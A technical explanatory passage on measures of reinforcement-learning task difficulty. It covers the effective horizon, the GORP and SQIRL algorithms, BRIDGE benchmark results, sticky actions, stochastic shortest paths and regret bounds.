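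### Two earlier attempts at a better measure

Since L misses so much, theorists have looked for other properties of a task that would predict its learning cost. One is the covering length, which measures how long a learner needs to try everything. Liu and Brunskill, following a 2003 definition, count the steps needed to take every action in every state at least once with probability 1/2, from any starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues count episodes instead, and for deterministic tasks they obtain the limit

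N ≤ T × covering length

Once the learner has seen the result of every action in every state, it can calculate an optimal policy without further trials.

Covering length captures the difference between the corridor and the chain. Liu and Brunskill bound it using the long-run share of time a random explorer spends in each state and how tight the bottlenecks between states are. In the chain, the share of time halves with each state to the right, so the share spent in the last state shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer.

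However, covering length ignores rewards. Suppose the ten-step lock gives one point for each correct action up to the first mistake, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. A learner can find the solution in 40 attempts by trying all four actions at the first step, keeping the one that earned a point, and doing the same at each later step. Covering every state by random play would take about 15 million attempts.

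The effective planning window takes rewards into account. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning In Continuous State Spaces* (Malik, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for games that a player wins by avoiding failure until the end. A game has a window of C steps if any player who has not yet failed could still have won by playing perfectly from their position C steps earlier. In Pong, C is at most the number of steps the paddle needs to cross its side of the screen, which Malik and colleagues put at 15 or fewer in a game of at least 200 steps.

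They give an algorithm whose number of attempts grows with T³ × A^(2C+2), along with factors for the required accuracy and the size of the policy. They also note that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in C. The guarantee is a vast improvement over A^T but still far from practical. With three actions, C = 15 and T = 200, T³ × A^(2C+2) alone comes to about 10^22 attempts.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that this definition did not fit their environments, because it requires every attempt to either be optimal or end early in failure. They use a simpler one. The window W is the smallest number of steps for which a player can always act optimally by maximising the reward over the next W steps and ignoring everything later. To learn such a task, the learner tries all A^W sequences from its current position, fixes the best first action, and repeats this at each of the T steps. Each trial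 takes an episode of T steps, so

N ≤ T² × A^W

In the lock that gives a point for each correct action, W is 1 and the limit is 10² × 4 = 400 steps, which matches the 40 attempts above. If the lock instead gives all the points at the end of the episode, W becomes 10 and the limit jumps to about 105 million steps. Yet the task is no harder, because an attempt always ends with at least one point if its first action is correct and zero otherwise. The learner can still find each action in four attempts, whatever it does after that action.

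The window therefore leaves out what a learner can infer from rewards far in the future. Even so, across Laidlaw and colleagues' 155 environments, the limit based on the window was a better guide than the covering-length limit to how much training PPO actually needed.

### When solution length is enough

Solution length L alone predicts learning cost when the cost has the form b^L and b is about the same for every task being compared. This requires that the reward comes only at the end, that there are no checkpoints the learner can use, and that the odds of staying on a route that works are similar at each step. Those odds depend on the starting policy, how many such routes there are, and whether the learner can recover from mistakes. The learner must also explore without direction, or face so many states that direction doesn't help.

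A set of locks with the same number of actions meets these conditions, and tasks that an experimenter lengthens by adding steps of the same kind might too. Tasks from different domains usually won't, because b differs between them. A difference in b can easily outweigh a difference in L, which is why the hundred-step task takes 38,000 attempts while the ten-step task takes a million.

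## The effective horizon: how far ahead a learner must search

In about two thirds of the 155 games and gridworlds that Laidlaw and colleagues mapped, a learner can find an optimal policy from random play. It estimates each action's Q-value under the random policy, which gives every action the same probability in every state, and then acts greedily, taking the action with the highest Q-value. On the nine-square board, this greedy agent heads for the exit.

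The team named their collection BRIDGE. They checked for this property in each environment and trained PPO there, counting PPO as successful if it found an optimal policy within five million steps.

| Is acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values optimal? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 environments | 24 environments |
| No | 15 environments | 36 environments |

PPO solved 77% of the 104 environments with the property and 29% of those without it. But 33 of the 104 are BRIDGE gridworlds that give a reward only for reaching a goal, and the team prove that every task of this kind has the property. This is because, after any action, a random player has some chance of reaching the goal if it is still reachable and no chance otherwise. Without the gridworlds, the property holds in 71 of 122 environments. PPO solved 76% of those 71, so the link with PPO's success remains.

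The property alone does not make a task easy. The ten-step lock has it too, since only the correct first action has a Q-value above zero, but that value is 1 in 262,144, so a learner would need a huge number of random attempts to notice it. A useful measure of difficulty must also count those attempts.

### GORP, step by step

To count them, Laidlaw and colleagues designed a simple learning algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It has two settings: k, the number of actions it looks ahead, and m, the number of times it tries each possibility. It works as follows:

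1. Start at the first step of the episode, with no actions fixed.
2. List every possible sequence of the next k actions. With A actions to choose from, there are A^k sequences.
3. Play m episodes for each sequence. In each episode, repeat the actions fixed so far, take the k actions in the sequence, and then act at random until the end.
4. Average the reward that those m episodes earned from the current step onwards.
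5. Find the sequence with the highest average, and fix its first action only.
6. Move to the next step and repeat, until all T actions are fixed.

Step 3 relies on deterministic outcomes, because repeating the same actions must always lead back to the same position. The algorithm makes T choices, each of which takes A^k × m episodes of T steps, so its total cost is

T² × A^k × m

environment steps. With k = 1, GORP estimates the random policy's Q-values and acts greedily on them.

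### From GORP to the effective horizon

In some tasks, k = 1 is not enough. Suppose the ten-step lock gives a reward of 1 for the correct sequence, but one of the wrong first actions immediately gives 0.75. Random play after the correct first action almost never opens the lock, so the wrong action looks far better. It still looks better when GORP looks ahead nine actions, because the last action is then random and the correct route averages only 0.25. GORP therefore has to look ahead all ten actions.

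The formal version starts with the random policy's Q-values, written Q¹, and improves them one step at a time:

Qⁱ⁺¹(s, a) = R(s, a) + the highest value of Qⁱ(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Each round, called a step of Q-value iteration (QVI), replaces one random action with the best available one. Qᵏ(s, a) is therefore the expected reward from taking action a, choosing the next k − 1 actions as well as possible, and then playing at random. A task is k-QVI-solvable if acting greedily on Qᵏ is always optimal, regardless of how the agent breaks ties. Most BRIDGE environments need only a small k, with exceptions such as Breakout, which needs k = 105 when capped at 200 steps.

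For each k, let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. If no m is enough, m_k is infinite. Then

H_k = k + log_A(m_k)

and the effective horizon H is the smallest H_k for any k. Since A^H equals A^k × m_k for the best choice of k, GORP's cost with the best settings is

T² × A^H

The logarithm converts repeated attempts into an equivalent number of lookahead steps. With four actions available at each step, trying each sequence four times instead of once takes as many attempts as looking one action further ahead, so both add 1 to H.

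The nine-square board is small enough to work through by hand, assuming that GORP breaks ties at random. When GORP looks one move ahead, it needs five attempts per sequence (m = 5) for a 50% chance of finding a route, so H₁ = 1 + log₄ 5, or about 2.16. When it looks two moves ahead, it needs only one attempt per sequence, so H₂ = 2. Looking further ahead takes more steps, so H is 2 and GORP needs 4² × 4² = 256 steps. In the version whose exit opens only after right, up, up, right, H rises to 3.5 and GORP needs 2,048 steps. The shortest solution is four moves in both versions, but the effective horizon is larger for the version that is harder to learn.

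H is not directly comparable between tasks with different numbers of actions, A, because each extra step of H multiplies the number of samples needed by A. In BRIDGE, A ranges from 3 to 18. Comparing T² × A^H avoids this problem.

### The gap between the best action and the next best

The definition of H doesn't provide a way to calculate it without running GORP many times. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore prove an upper limit that uses only the Q-values and the rewards still available. It applies to k-QVI-solvable tasks with no negative rewards:

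H_k ≤ k + max log_A(Qᵏ × V* / Δ²) + log_A(6 ln(2T × A^k))

V* is the most reward an agent can still earn from a given state. The gap, Δ, is the difference between the highest and next-highest values of Qᵏ in that state, with ties for first place counted as one value. The maximum is over all actions in all states that an optimal policy might visit.

The middle term measures how many attempts GORP needs to tell the best action from the rest. Δ is squared because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many attempts. The product Qᵏ × V* limits how much the reward can vary between attempts. The last term accounts for the risk that one unlucky average among GORP's many comparisons leads to a wrong choice, and it grows very slowly with T.

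### Four examples

In the plain ten-step lock with four actions, only one sequence is rewarded, so the correct first action has a Q-value of 1/4⁹ and every other first action has 0. Q and Δ are therefore both 1/4⁹, while V* is 1. The middle term is log₄(4⁹) = 9, and adding k = 1 gives 10, the length of the solution. The last term adds 2.4, but H can't exceed 10, because GORP could look ahead ten actions and try every sequence once. In this kind of task, H is close to L, and solution length predicts how much experience learning takes.

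**A reward for every correct action.** In the lock that gives a point for each correct action up to the first mistake, GORP needs to look only one action ahead and try each action once. H is therefore exactly 1, and GORP takes 400 steps, the same as the limit based on the effective planning window. The formula is less precise here, giving a limit on H of about 4.8. That limit grows only with the logarithm of T, so it would be almost the same for a much longer lock.

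If the lock gives all those points at the end of the episode, the Q-values and H stay the same. GORP plays every episode to the end, so unlike the effective planning window, it counts rewards that arrive long after the actions it compares.

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. BRIDGE allows about two actions a second, so a cap of 50 steps covers 25 seconds of play. The best possible score is 6, and random play averages 0.14. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal, and the formula gives H ≤ 10.2. The upper limit on the steps needed to learn is therefore 50² × 3^10.2, or about 1.8 × 10⁸.

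That is far below the worst case of 10²⁵, but still more than a hundred times the ceiling of 1.5 million steps for PPO and DQN. The difference is larger in the detailed results, where PPO took 329,000 steps and DQN took 40,000.

Part of the excess comes from the formula, which uses the hardest state on any optimal route, even one that GORP would almost never reach. For their experiments, the team calculated tighter limits by working backwards through each map and bounding GORP's chance of a mistake at every state. This lowers Freeway's limit on H to 8.1 and its cost limit to 18 million steps. They did the same for other caps:

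| Freeway cap | Limit on H | Steps PPO needed | Steps DQN needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 8.1 | 329,000 | 40,000 |
| 70 | 9.1 | 1.14 million | 185,000 |
| 100 | 55.4 | Over 5 million | Over 5 million |
| 200 | 30.3 | Over 5 million | 2.88 million |

The limit on H barely changes as the step cap rises from 20 to 70, jumps at 100, and falls again at 200. DQN likewise fails at 100 steps and succeeds at 200. But both algorithms failed only narrowly at 100 steps, ending with 12 of a possible 13 points. In BRIDGE, only an optimal score counts as a success, so an algorithm that fails may still have learned nearly everything about the game.

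### Does it predict what PPO and DQN need?

GORP fixes one action at a time and never revises it, while PPO and DQN keep adjusting a neural network. To relate GORP to these algorithms, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed two versions of it, one that updates its policy as PPO does and one that fits Q-values as DQN does. The same gap formula limits the number of samples both versions need, although the PPO-style result covers only tasks where k = 1 is enough. They also prove that for some tasks with an effective horizon of at most H, no algorithm can beat GORP by more than a factor of roughly 2H. These tasks consist of several locks in a row, with a reward after each.

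For the experiments, they trained PPO and DQN for up to five million steps in every BRIDGE environment. They ran each of two settings per algorithm five times, took the median number of steps to an optimal policy, and kept the better setting. PPO solved 95 environments and DQN solved 117. They then compared these costs with the effective-horizon limit and the four older limits:

| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO / DQN | Typical error factor, PPO / DQN | Accuracy on solved or not, PPO / DQN |
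|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ / 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 63% / 76% |
| Covering length | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 million / 3.9 million | 72% / 85% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 75% / 85% |
| R-MAX | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 67% / 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 86% / 86% |
| The other algorithm's cost | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 85% / 99% |

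The correlations and error factors cover only the environments that the algorithm solved. An error factor of 31 means that half the predictions were within a factor of 31 of the number of environment steps the algorithm actually needed. The R-MAX limit is often close to the actual number, but it ranks environments poorly, probably because it assumes directed exploration, which PPO and DQN don't use.

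Ranking environments by effective horizon matches their ranking by the number of samples PPO or DQN needs about as well as the two algorithms' rankings match each other, which is impressive for a quantity that involves no neural networks. The effective horizon predicts whether PPO will solve an environment much more accurately than the best older bound does, but its advantage for DQN is only one percentage point. Always predicting that DQN succeeds would be right 75% of the time, and the accuracy figures use the cutoff that worked best on these same environments. A fairer comparison is the chance that a randomly chosen solved environment has a smaller sample bound than a randomly chosen unsolved one. With the effective horizon, this chance was 92% for both algorithms, compared with 78% for PPO and 88% for DQN with the best older bound.

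The sample of 155 is also less varied than it looks, because 28 of the 67 Atari environments are versions of Atlantis, Breakout, Freeway or Pong with different caps.

The experiments did not include L as a separate predictor, but two of the gridworlds can be compared at the same L. The only reward in a gridworld is at the goal, so the planning window must cover the whole path from the start, and its length equals L. Both gridworlds have the same number of states and actions and a shortest solution of 21 actions, but the obstacles are walls in one and lava, which ends the episode on contact, in the other. The effective-horizon limit is 2.5 billion steps with walls and 1.2 trillion with lava. PPO and DQN solved the version with walls in 542,000 and 1.26 million steps, respectively, and both failed on the version with lava. As with the corridor and the chain, the difference in difficulty came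 from whether the agent could recover from a mistake.

### Changing the reward or the starting policy

Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress to make a task easier to learn. It is a useful test of difficulty measures because it leaves the map, the available actions and the route to the goal unchanged. Any measure based only on these, including L, predicts no change in how hard the task is to learn.

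Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the 33 gridworlds. They gave the agent credit for moving closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects, and took the credit away if it moved back or closed a door. This method, potential-based shaping, is meant to leave the optimal policy unchanged. They then compared the predicted and actual changes in cost wherever an algorithm had solved both the original and the shaped version:

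| Predictor | Correlation, PPO / DQN | Typical error factor, PPO / DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 / 0.35 | 2.4 / 12 |
| Effective planning window | 0.20 / 0.70 | 2.1 / 12 |
| Limits that do not depend on reward | 0 / 0 | 1.3 / 1.9 |

The effective horizon was better than the window at predicting which changes would help PPO most, but the window was much better for DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon "accurately captures" the effect of shaping, which seems too generous because predicting no change at all gave the smallest errors. Shaping typically changed the amount of training needed by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, and the effective horizon often predicted much larger changes.

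The choice of cases may explain some of this. The comparison left out pairs where an algorithm failed on the original task but succeeded on the shaped one, because the original task had no measurement to compare against. Those would be the cases where shaping helped most.

Starting from a trained policy also leaves L unchanged. For 82 Atari and Procgen environments, the team started PPO from a policy trained on either recordings of human play or other levels of the same game. They recalculated H using this policy instead of random play to finish GORP's episodes. They report that the new values accurately predicted the change in how much training PPO needed, while predictions from covering length were far off. The other three limits don't depend on the starting policy, so they could not predict any change.

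The theory also suggests how starting from a trained policy can make learning harder. In the PPO-style version of GORP, the upper bound on the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/(A × p), where A is the number of actions and p is the lowest probability that the policy gives to any action. With four actions, a policy that gives one of them a probability of 0.01 has a bound 25 times higher than a uniformly random policy would. For this reason, the team trained their starting policies to keep some randomness.

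### Where the measure fails

Calculating the limit on H requires a complete map of the task. Laidlaw and colleagues excluded games with more than 100 million states, and they cut Montezuma's Revenge to 15 steps to stay under that limit. Building and analysing each map took up to about five days on as many as 128 processor threads. A computer with such a map can also work out the optimal policy without any training. The effective horizon is therefore better suited to explaining why an algorithm succeeded or failed than to forecasting how much training a new task will need.

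Full-length Atari games were impossible to map, so they compared the algorithms directly by training GORP, PPO and DQN on deterministic versions of seven games, with up to 30 minutes of play per episode. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. This suggests that looking one action ahead and then playing at random can work in long games too, but the comparison doesn't give a value of H for any of the games.

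The measure also leaves out generalisation, the ability to reuse in one situation what was learned in another. In Pong with a cap of 30 steps, the effective-horizon limit is about 5 billion steps. GORP needed 84 million, PPO 141,000 and DQN 97,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the neural networks learn once how to hit the ball and apply the skill in every rally, while GORP has to learn each action separately. The limit is even further off in Road Runner with a cap of ten steps, where it is 2.5 × 10¹⁴ steps and PPO needed 81,000. GORP needed only 2.2 million there, so most of that error comes from how the limit is calculated rather than from generalisation.

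The original 2023 measure also assumes that outcomes are never random and that the agent chooses from a fixed list of separate actions, which excludes tasks such as setting the exact force of a robot's motor. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) later extended the measure to random outcomes.

A more demanding test is to choose tasks for their long effective horizons and see whether algorithms struggle. *The Effective Horizon Challenge* (Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, presented at ICML's *Exploration in AI Today (EXAIT)* workshop in July 2025) did this with 43 environments. The environments have few states, short episodes, shaped rewards and no randomness, all of which should make them easier. PPO still found an optimal policy in only 8 of them and DQN in 12, compared with 95 and 117 of the 155 in BRIDGE. This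 is stronger evidence than the original correlations, because the measure was used to find hard tasks that looked easy by other standards. However, the same group invented the measure, and a low success rate across the whole set doesn't show how well H ranks the tasks within it.

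## Tasks with random outcomes

The environments in the Effective Horizon Challenge, like those in BRIDGE, are deterministic, so an agent that repeats its actions gets the same result. In many other tasks, the same actions can lead to different results, for example when a robot's gripper slips or a web page loads too slowly. The shortest successful sequence of actions then describes the task poorly, since a sequence that worked once may fail the next time.

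### Fixed sequences and rules that react

Suppose an agent presses a button and one of two doors opens at random. A fixed sequence such as "press the button, go left" works half the time. The rule "press the button, then go through the open door" always works and takes no more actions. Researchers call a fixed sequence an open-loop solution, because the agent's observations don't change it. A closed-loop solution is a policy, under which the agent picks each action after observing the result of the last one.

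In a deterministic task an open-loop solution is enough, and an agent can score well by memorising one. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested this on Atari games with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the histories of play it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for something better. They then added sticky actions. At each step there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. These are average scores near the end of 50 million frames of training:

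| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five deterministic games. With sticky actions, the Brute lost more than 60% of its score in every game, while DQN's scores changed by 11% at most. The Brute records what it observes, but a random game rarely repeats a long history exactly, so those records are of little use.

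Randomising only the start of the game does not have this effect. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic afterwards, so an agent can memorise a sequence of actions for each starting position.

Sticky actions can still make a game harder for agents that react to what they observe. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for reinforcement learning, reports that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, though Rainbow kept its lead.

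Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper drops a block at random. The agent carries on without looking again, so it keeps failing even though its overall reasoning about the task is correct.

### Which length to count

Suppose a task has two routes to the exit. The short route takes three steps and works 10% of the time, and the long route takes eight steps and works 95% of the time. If a route fails, the agent finds out at the end and returns to the start.

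An agent that always takes the short route needs ten attempts on average, or 30 steps. On the long route it needs 1/0.95 attempts, or about 8.4 steps.

| Measure | Short route only | Long route only |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible success | 3 steps | 8 steps |
| Expected steps to success | 30 | 8.4 |
| Steps for at least a 50% chance of success | 21 | 8 |
| Steps for at least a 95% chance | 87 | 8 |
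| Steps for at least a 99% chance | 132 | 16 |

Measuring a task by its shortest possible success makes the short route look better, and the result would still be three steps if that route worked one time in a million. Wang, Bai and colleagues' definition of a task's horizon does not specify whether to count the steps in a lucky run or an average one. For a robot with an unreliable gripper, the two counts can differ greatly.

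The smallest expected number of steps is the closest equivalent of L. Finding it is a case of the stochastic shortest path problem, in which each step carries a penalty and an agent must reach a goal with the lowest expected total penalty. Here the penalty is 1 per step. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, trace the problem to earlier work on intercepting a randomly moving target as quickly as possible. If every action has only one possible result, the solution is an ordinary shortest path of length L.

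Let J(s) be the least expected cost from state s. It satisfies

J(s) = the lowest value, over all actions, of (cost of the action + expected J of the next state)

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that, under conditions this example meets, the equation has one solution and that repeated substitution converges to it. If each route counts as a single action, the equation for the start is

J = min(3 + 0.9J, 8 + 0.05J)

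Starting from J = 0, successive rounds give 3, 5.7, 8.13, 8.41 and 8.42. The short route looks better in the first three rounds because they do not yet fully account for having to try again.

The method assumes that the task has what Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a proper policy, one that reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Some tasks have no such policy. When Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues added sticky actions to one of the BRIDGE gridworlds with lava, even the best policy reached the goal only 41% of the time. In the matching gridworld with walls instead of lava, the best policy always reached the goal. The expected number of steps to success in the lava version is infinite because the agent can die before reaching the goal.

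A third option is to choose a success probability and count the steps needed to reach it. This works for the lava gridworld if the chosen probability is at most 41%. Papers that cite *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* study related versions with deadlines and threshold probabilities.

The number of steps an agent needs depends heavily on the chosen probability of success. If the agent can switch routes, it needs three steps for a 10% chance of success, six for 19% and eight for 95%. The best policy also depends on how many steps remain. With fewer than eight left, the agent should take the short route, because it has no time for the long one.

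The diameter, D, describes a whole environment instead of a single goal. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) defines it so that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. On the nine-square board, where the agent can move freely between squares, D is 4. If each move had a 50% chance of doing nothing, D would be 8, and at 90% it would be 40.

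Because the diameter covers every pair of states, states that are irrelevant to the task can make it large. Suppose the short route ends in a side room that the agent cannot reach any other way. D is then at least 30, even though the agent can reach the exit in 8.4 steps on average without entering that room. If the agent can make a move that it can never undo, D is infinite. For tasks with a goal, *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version called the SSP-diameter, which is the smallest expected number of steps to the goal from the worst starting state.

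### What these lengths imply for learning

Theorists use these quantities to bound a learner's regret, which is the total reward it loses, or the extra penalty it incurs, compared with the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Jaksch and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most D × S × √(A × n), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and n the total number of steps. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than √(D × S × A × n). *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) lowers the upper bound to √(D × Γ × S × A × n), where Γ is the largest number of different states that one action can lead to. The gap between the upper and lower bounds therefore grows with Γ.

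For tasks with a goal, the limits on regret depend on B, the best policy's expected cost from the worst starting state. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm with regret of at most about B × S × √(A × K) after K episodes. *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) reduces this to B × √(S × A × K) when B is at least 1, which matches the lower limit.

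Dividing that result by K gives an average excess cost of B × √(S × A / K) per episode. Reducing the excess to 10% of B therefore takes about 100 × S × A episodes, whatever B is. If each step has a cost of 1, an episode under a good policy lasts at most about B steps on average, so the total number of steps needed grows in proportion to B rather than exponentially. This is because these algorithms, like R-MAX, explore in a directed way.

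The fastest policy does not always have the lowest cost. *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarial Costs and Known Transition* (Chen, 2020) studies tasks in which the costs can change between episodes but the learner knows how its actions affect the state. If the learner sees all the costs after each episode, the best possible regret over K episodes is about √(D × T* × K). Here D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes from the worst starting state, and T* is the expected number of steps the best policy takes. T* can be well above D if the best policy takes a long detour to avoid high costs.

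Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, tested how well the diameter tracks difficulty in small gridworlds. As they raised the chance that the agent's action would have no effect or be replaced with a random one, the diameter rose faster than linearly and overstated the increase in regret for a learner tuned to each gridworld. They explain that an agent with less control takes longer to reach a particular state, but its choices also matter less, so their value is easier to estimate. When they enlarged the gridworlds instead, the diameter grew almost linearly and understated the increase in regret. These results suggest that the diameter measures the difficulty of getting around an environment better than the difficulty of learning a task in it, though theorists still use it, for example in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*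 (2025).

### The stochastic effective horizon

PPO and DQN do not use directed exploration, so these limits cannot explain why they succeed. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues extended the effective horizon to random outcomes for this purpose. As before, Q¹ holds the random policy's Q-values, and each step of Q-value iteration improves them:

Qⁱ⁺¹(s, a) = R(s, a) + the expected value, over possible next states s′, of the highest Qⁱ(s′, a′)

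The formula takes the highest value separately for each possible next state, which corresponds to an agent that reacts to what happened. In the two-door example, pressing the button is worth 1 because the agent can go through whichever door opens. If the agent had to choose a door beforehand, pressing the button would be worth only 0.5.

If acting greedily on Qᵏ is optimal, then

H̄_k = k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)

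and otherwise H̄_k is infinite. The stochastic effective horizon, H̄, is the smallest H̄_k for any k. The k-gap, Δ_k, is the smallest gap between the best and next-best actions' Qᵏ values in any state at any step. The formula assumes rewards scaled so that an episode's total is between 0 and 1.

The plain ten-step lock with four actions has no randomness, but it shows how the formula works. When k = 1, the gap at the first step is 1/4⁹, which gives H̄₁ = 1 + 18 = 19. Each extra step of lookahead adds 1 to k but makes the gap four times larger, which subtracts 2 from the logarithm. At k = 10 the gap is 1, so H̄ is 10, the same as the deterministic effective horizon. In general, the deterministic effective horizon is at most H̄ plus a small logarithmic term. Unlike the original definition, the new one does not depend on running GORP, which makes no sense when outcomes are random.

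The two routes show a weakness of the new definition. Suppose an episode lasts eight steps and the agent's only decision is which route to take whenever it is at the start, so A = 2. Under random play, choosing the long route first succeeds 95% of the time and choosing the short route first succeeds 14.5% of the time, including a possible second attempt. On its own, this gap of 0.805 would give an effective horizon of 1.6. But an agent that fails on the short route is back at the start with five steps left, when the short route has a 10% chance of success and the long route has none. This smaller gap of 0.1 raises H̄ to 1 + log₂ 100, or 7.6. The best policy takes the long route first and never faces that decision, yet its gap makes A^H̄ 65 times larger. The older gap formula for deterministic tasks avoids this problem because it includes only states that an optimal policy might visit.

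### SQIRL, step by step

Because GORP learns an open-loop solution, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues replaced it with an algorithm called SQIRL, for "shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning". It also has two settings, the lookahead k and the number of episodes m:

1. Start at the first step of the episode, i = 1, with no rules fixed.
2. Play m episodes, following the rules already fixed for steps before i and then acting at random until the end.
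3. Train a prediction model, such as a neural network, to predict the remaining reward from the state and action at step i + k − 1. This gives an estimate of Q¹.
4. If k is more than 1, work backwards to step i. At each step, train the model to predict the immediate reward plus the highest Q-value it has estimated for the next state. This gives an estimate of Qᵏ at step i.
5. Fix the rule for step i, which is to take the action with the highest estimated Qᵏ in whatever state the agent finds itself.
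6. Move to the next step and repeat, until every step has a rule.

The agent may never see the same state twice, but the model can combine evidence from similar states. Fixing the earlier rules also keeps the distribution of states at step i constant while the model learns about them.

In the simplest cases, the number of environment steps SQIRL needs is at most about

k × T³ × A^H̄_k × d / ε

Here d measures the complexity of the prediction model, and ε is how far the result may fall short of the best expected reward. The guarantee for neural networks has an extra factor of 5ᵏ. When the states are few enough to list, directed exploration has a limit of about T × S × A / ε², with no exponential term. But SQIRL's guarantee covers random exploration with a much wider range of prediction models.

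### Tests with sticky actions

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues made a sticky-action version of each of the 155 BRIDGE environments, again with a 25% chance that the previous action repeats. In more than half, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values (k = 1) earned a reward at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest. Many of the rest needed a k between 2 and 5. PPO was much more likely to solve environments where a low k was enough. The 95% standard is looser than the theory, which requires the greedy policy to be exactly optimal.

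They then trained four algorithms for five million steps in each environment. In a talk, Laidlaw put GORP's success rate in the deterministic versions at 73%.

| Algorithm | Solved, deterministic | Solved, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95 | 96 |
| DQN | 117 | 76 |
| SQIRL | Not reported | 69 |
| GORP | About 113 | 26 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because luck can help an algorithm pass the sticky-action test. Each algorithm was tested every 10,000 training steps, and it solved an environment if its average reward over 100 test episodes reached the exact optimum. Suppose the best policy succeeds 95% of the time and an algorithm has learned one that succeeds 92% of the time. It would have an 18% chance of passing a single test and an 86% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. In one version of the game FruitBot, DQN's best average was 2.24, above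 the true optimum of 1.99. Taking the median of five training runs reduces this problem but does not remove it.

SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. In environments that both algorithms in a pair solved, the rank correlation between the numbers of steps they needed was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO and 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, compared with 0.48 for PPO and DQN. SQIRL typically needed about 1.4 times as many steps as PPO and about as many as DQN. In six full-length Atari games, it scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two.

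This is good evidence that random exploration with a little lookahead can account for much of what PPO and DQN achieve. It is less direct evidence for H̄, because the comparisons are between algorithms and do not use the value of H̄. SQIRL also had more tuning, with a search over k and m in every environment.

Some of SQIRL's failures were narrow. In Freeway with a cap of 50 steps, for example, its best average was 5.67 points, compared with an optimum of 5.75. Breakout is a clearer exception, because PPO solved all eight versions, with caps from 10 to 200 steps, while SQIRL solved only the three shortest. The team tried values of k only up to 5, which may have been too low for the longer versions.

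### Randomness in the task and randomness in the agent

A language-model agent usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities its model gives, so two runs can differ even if the task is deterministic. A success rate alone does not show whether the task or the agent caused the variation between runs.

Suppose an agent flips a coin to choose between the short and long routes. It succeeds on 52.5% of first attempts, compared with 95% when it is made to take the long route and 10% when it is made to take the short one. The agent's choice of route accounts for 72% of the variance in its results, and chance within the task accounts for the other 28%. Better training could remove the variance due to route choice by teaching the agent to choose the long route, but no agent could succeed on more than 95% of first attempts.

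The simplest way to check whether a task is random is to record a real agent's actions from one run and replay them several times from the same starting point. If the results differ, the task is random. An experimenter can measure the agent's own randomness by fixing the task's random seed (the number that determines its sequence of random events) and varying the agent's seed between runs. Fixing the agent's seed and varying the task's seed measures the effect of chance in the task. Trying every combination of several task and agent seeds also shows whether the agent makes poor choices only in certain circumstances.

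The sticky-action experiments repeat both training and testing. SQIRL's finished policy always takes the same action in the same state at the same step, so differences among its 100 test episodes come from randomness in the task. Differences among the five training runs also reflect chance in how the algorithm explored and learned.

Fixing random seeds does not remove all the random variation between runs. If a simulator draws its random numbers in order, an agent that takes one extra action will get different random outcomes from then on, even with the same task seed. Tying each random number to a particular event, such as the third attempt to grip a block, makes comparisons between agents fairer. A language model running on a company's servers may also give different answers with the same seed, because small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can change which word comes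 next. Experimenters therefore need repeated runs even when they have fixed every seed they control.

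## Tasks the agent can only partly observe

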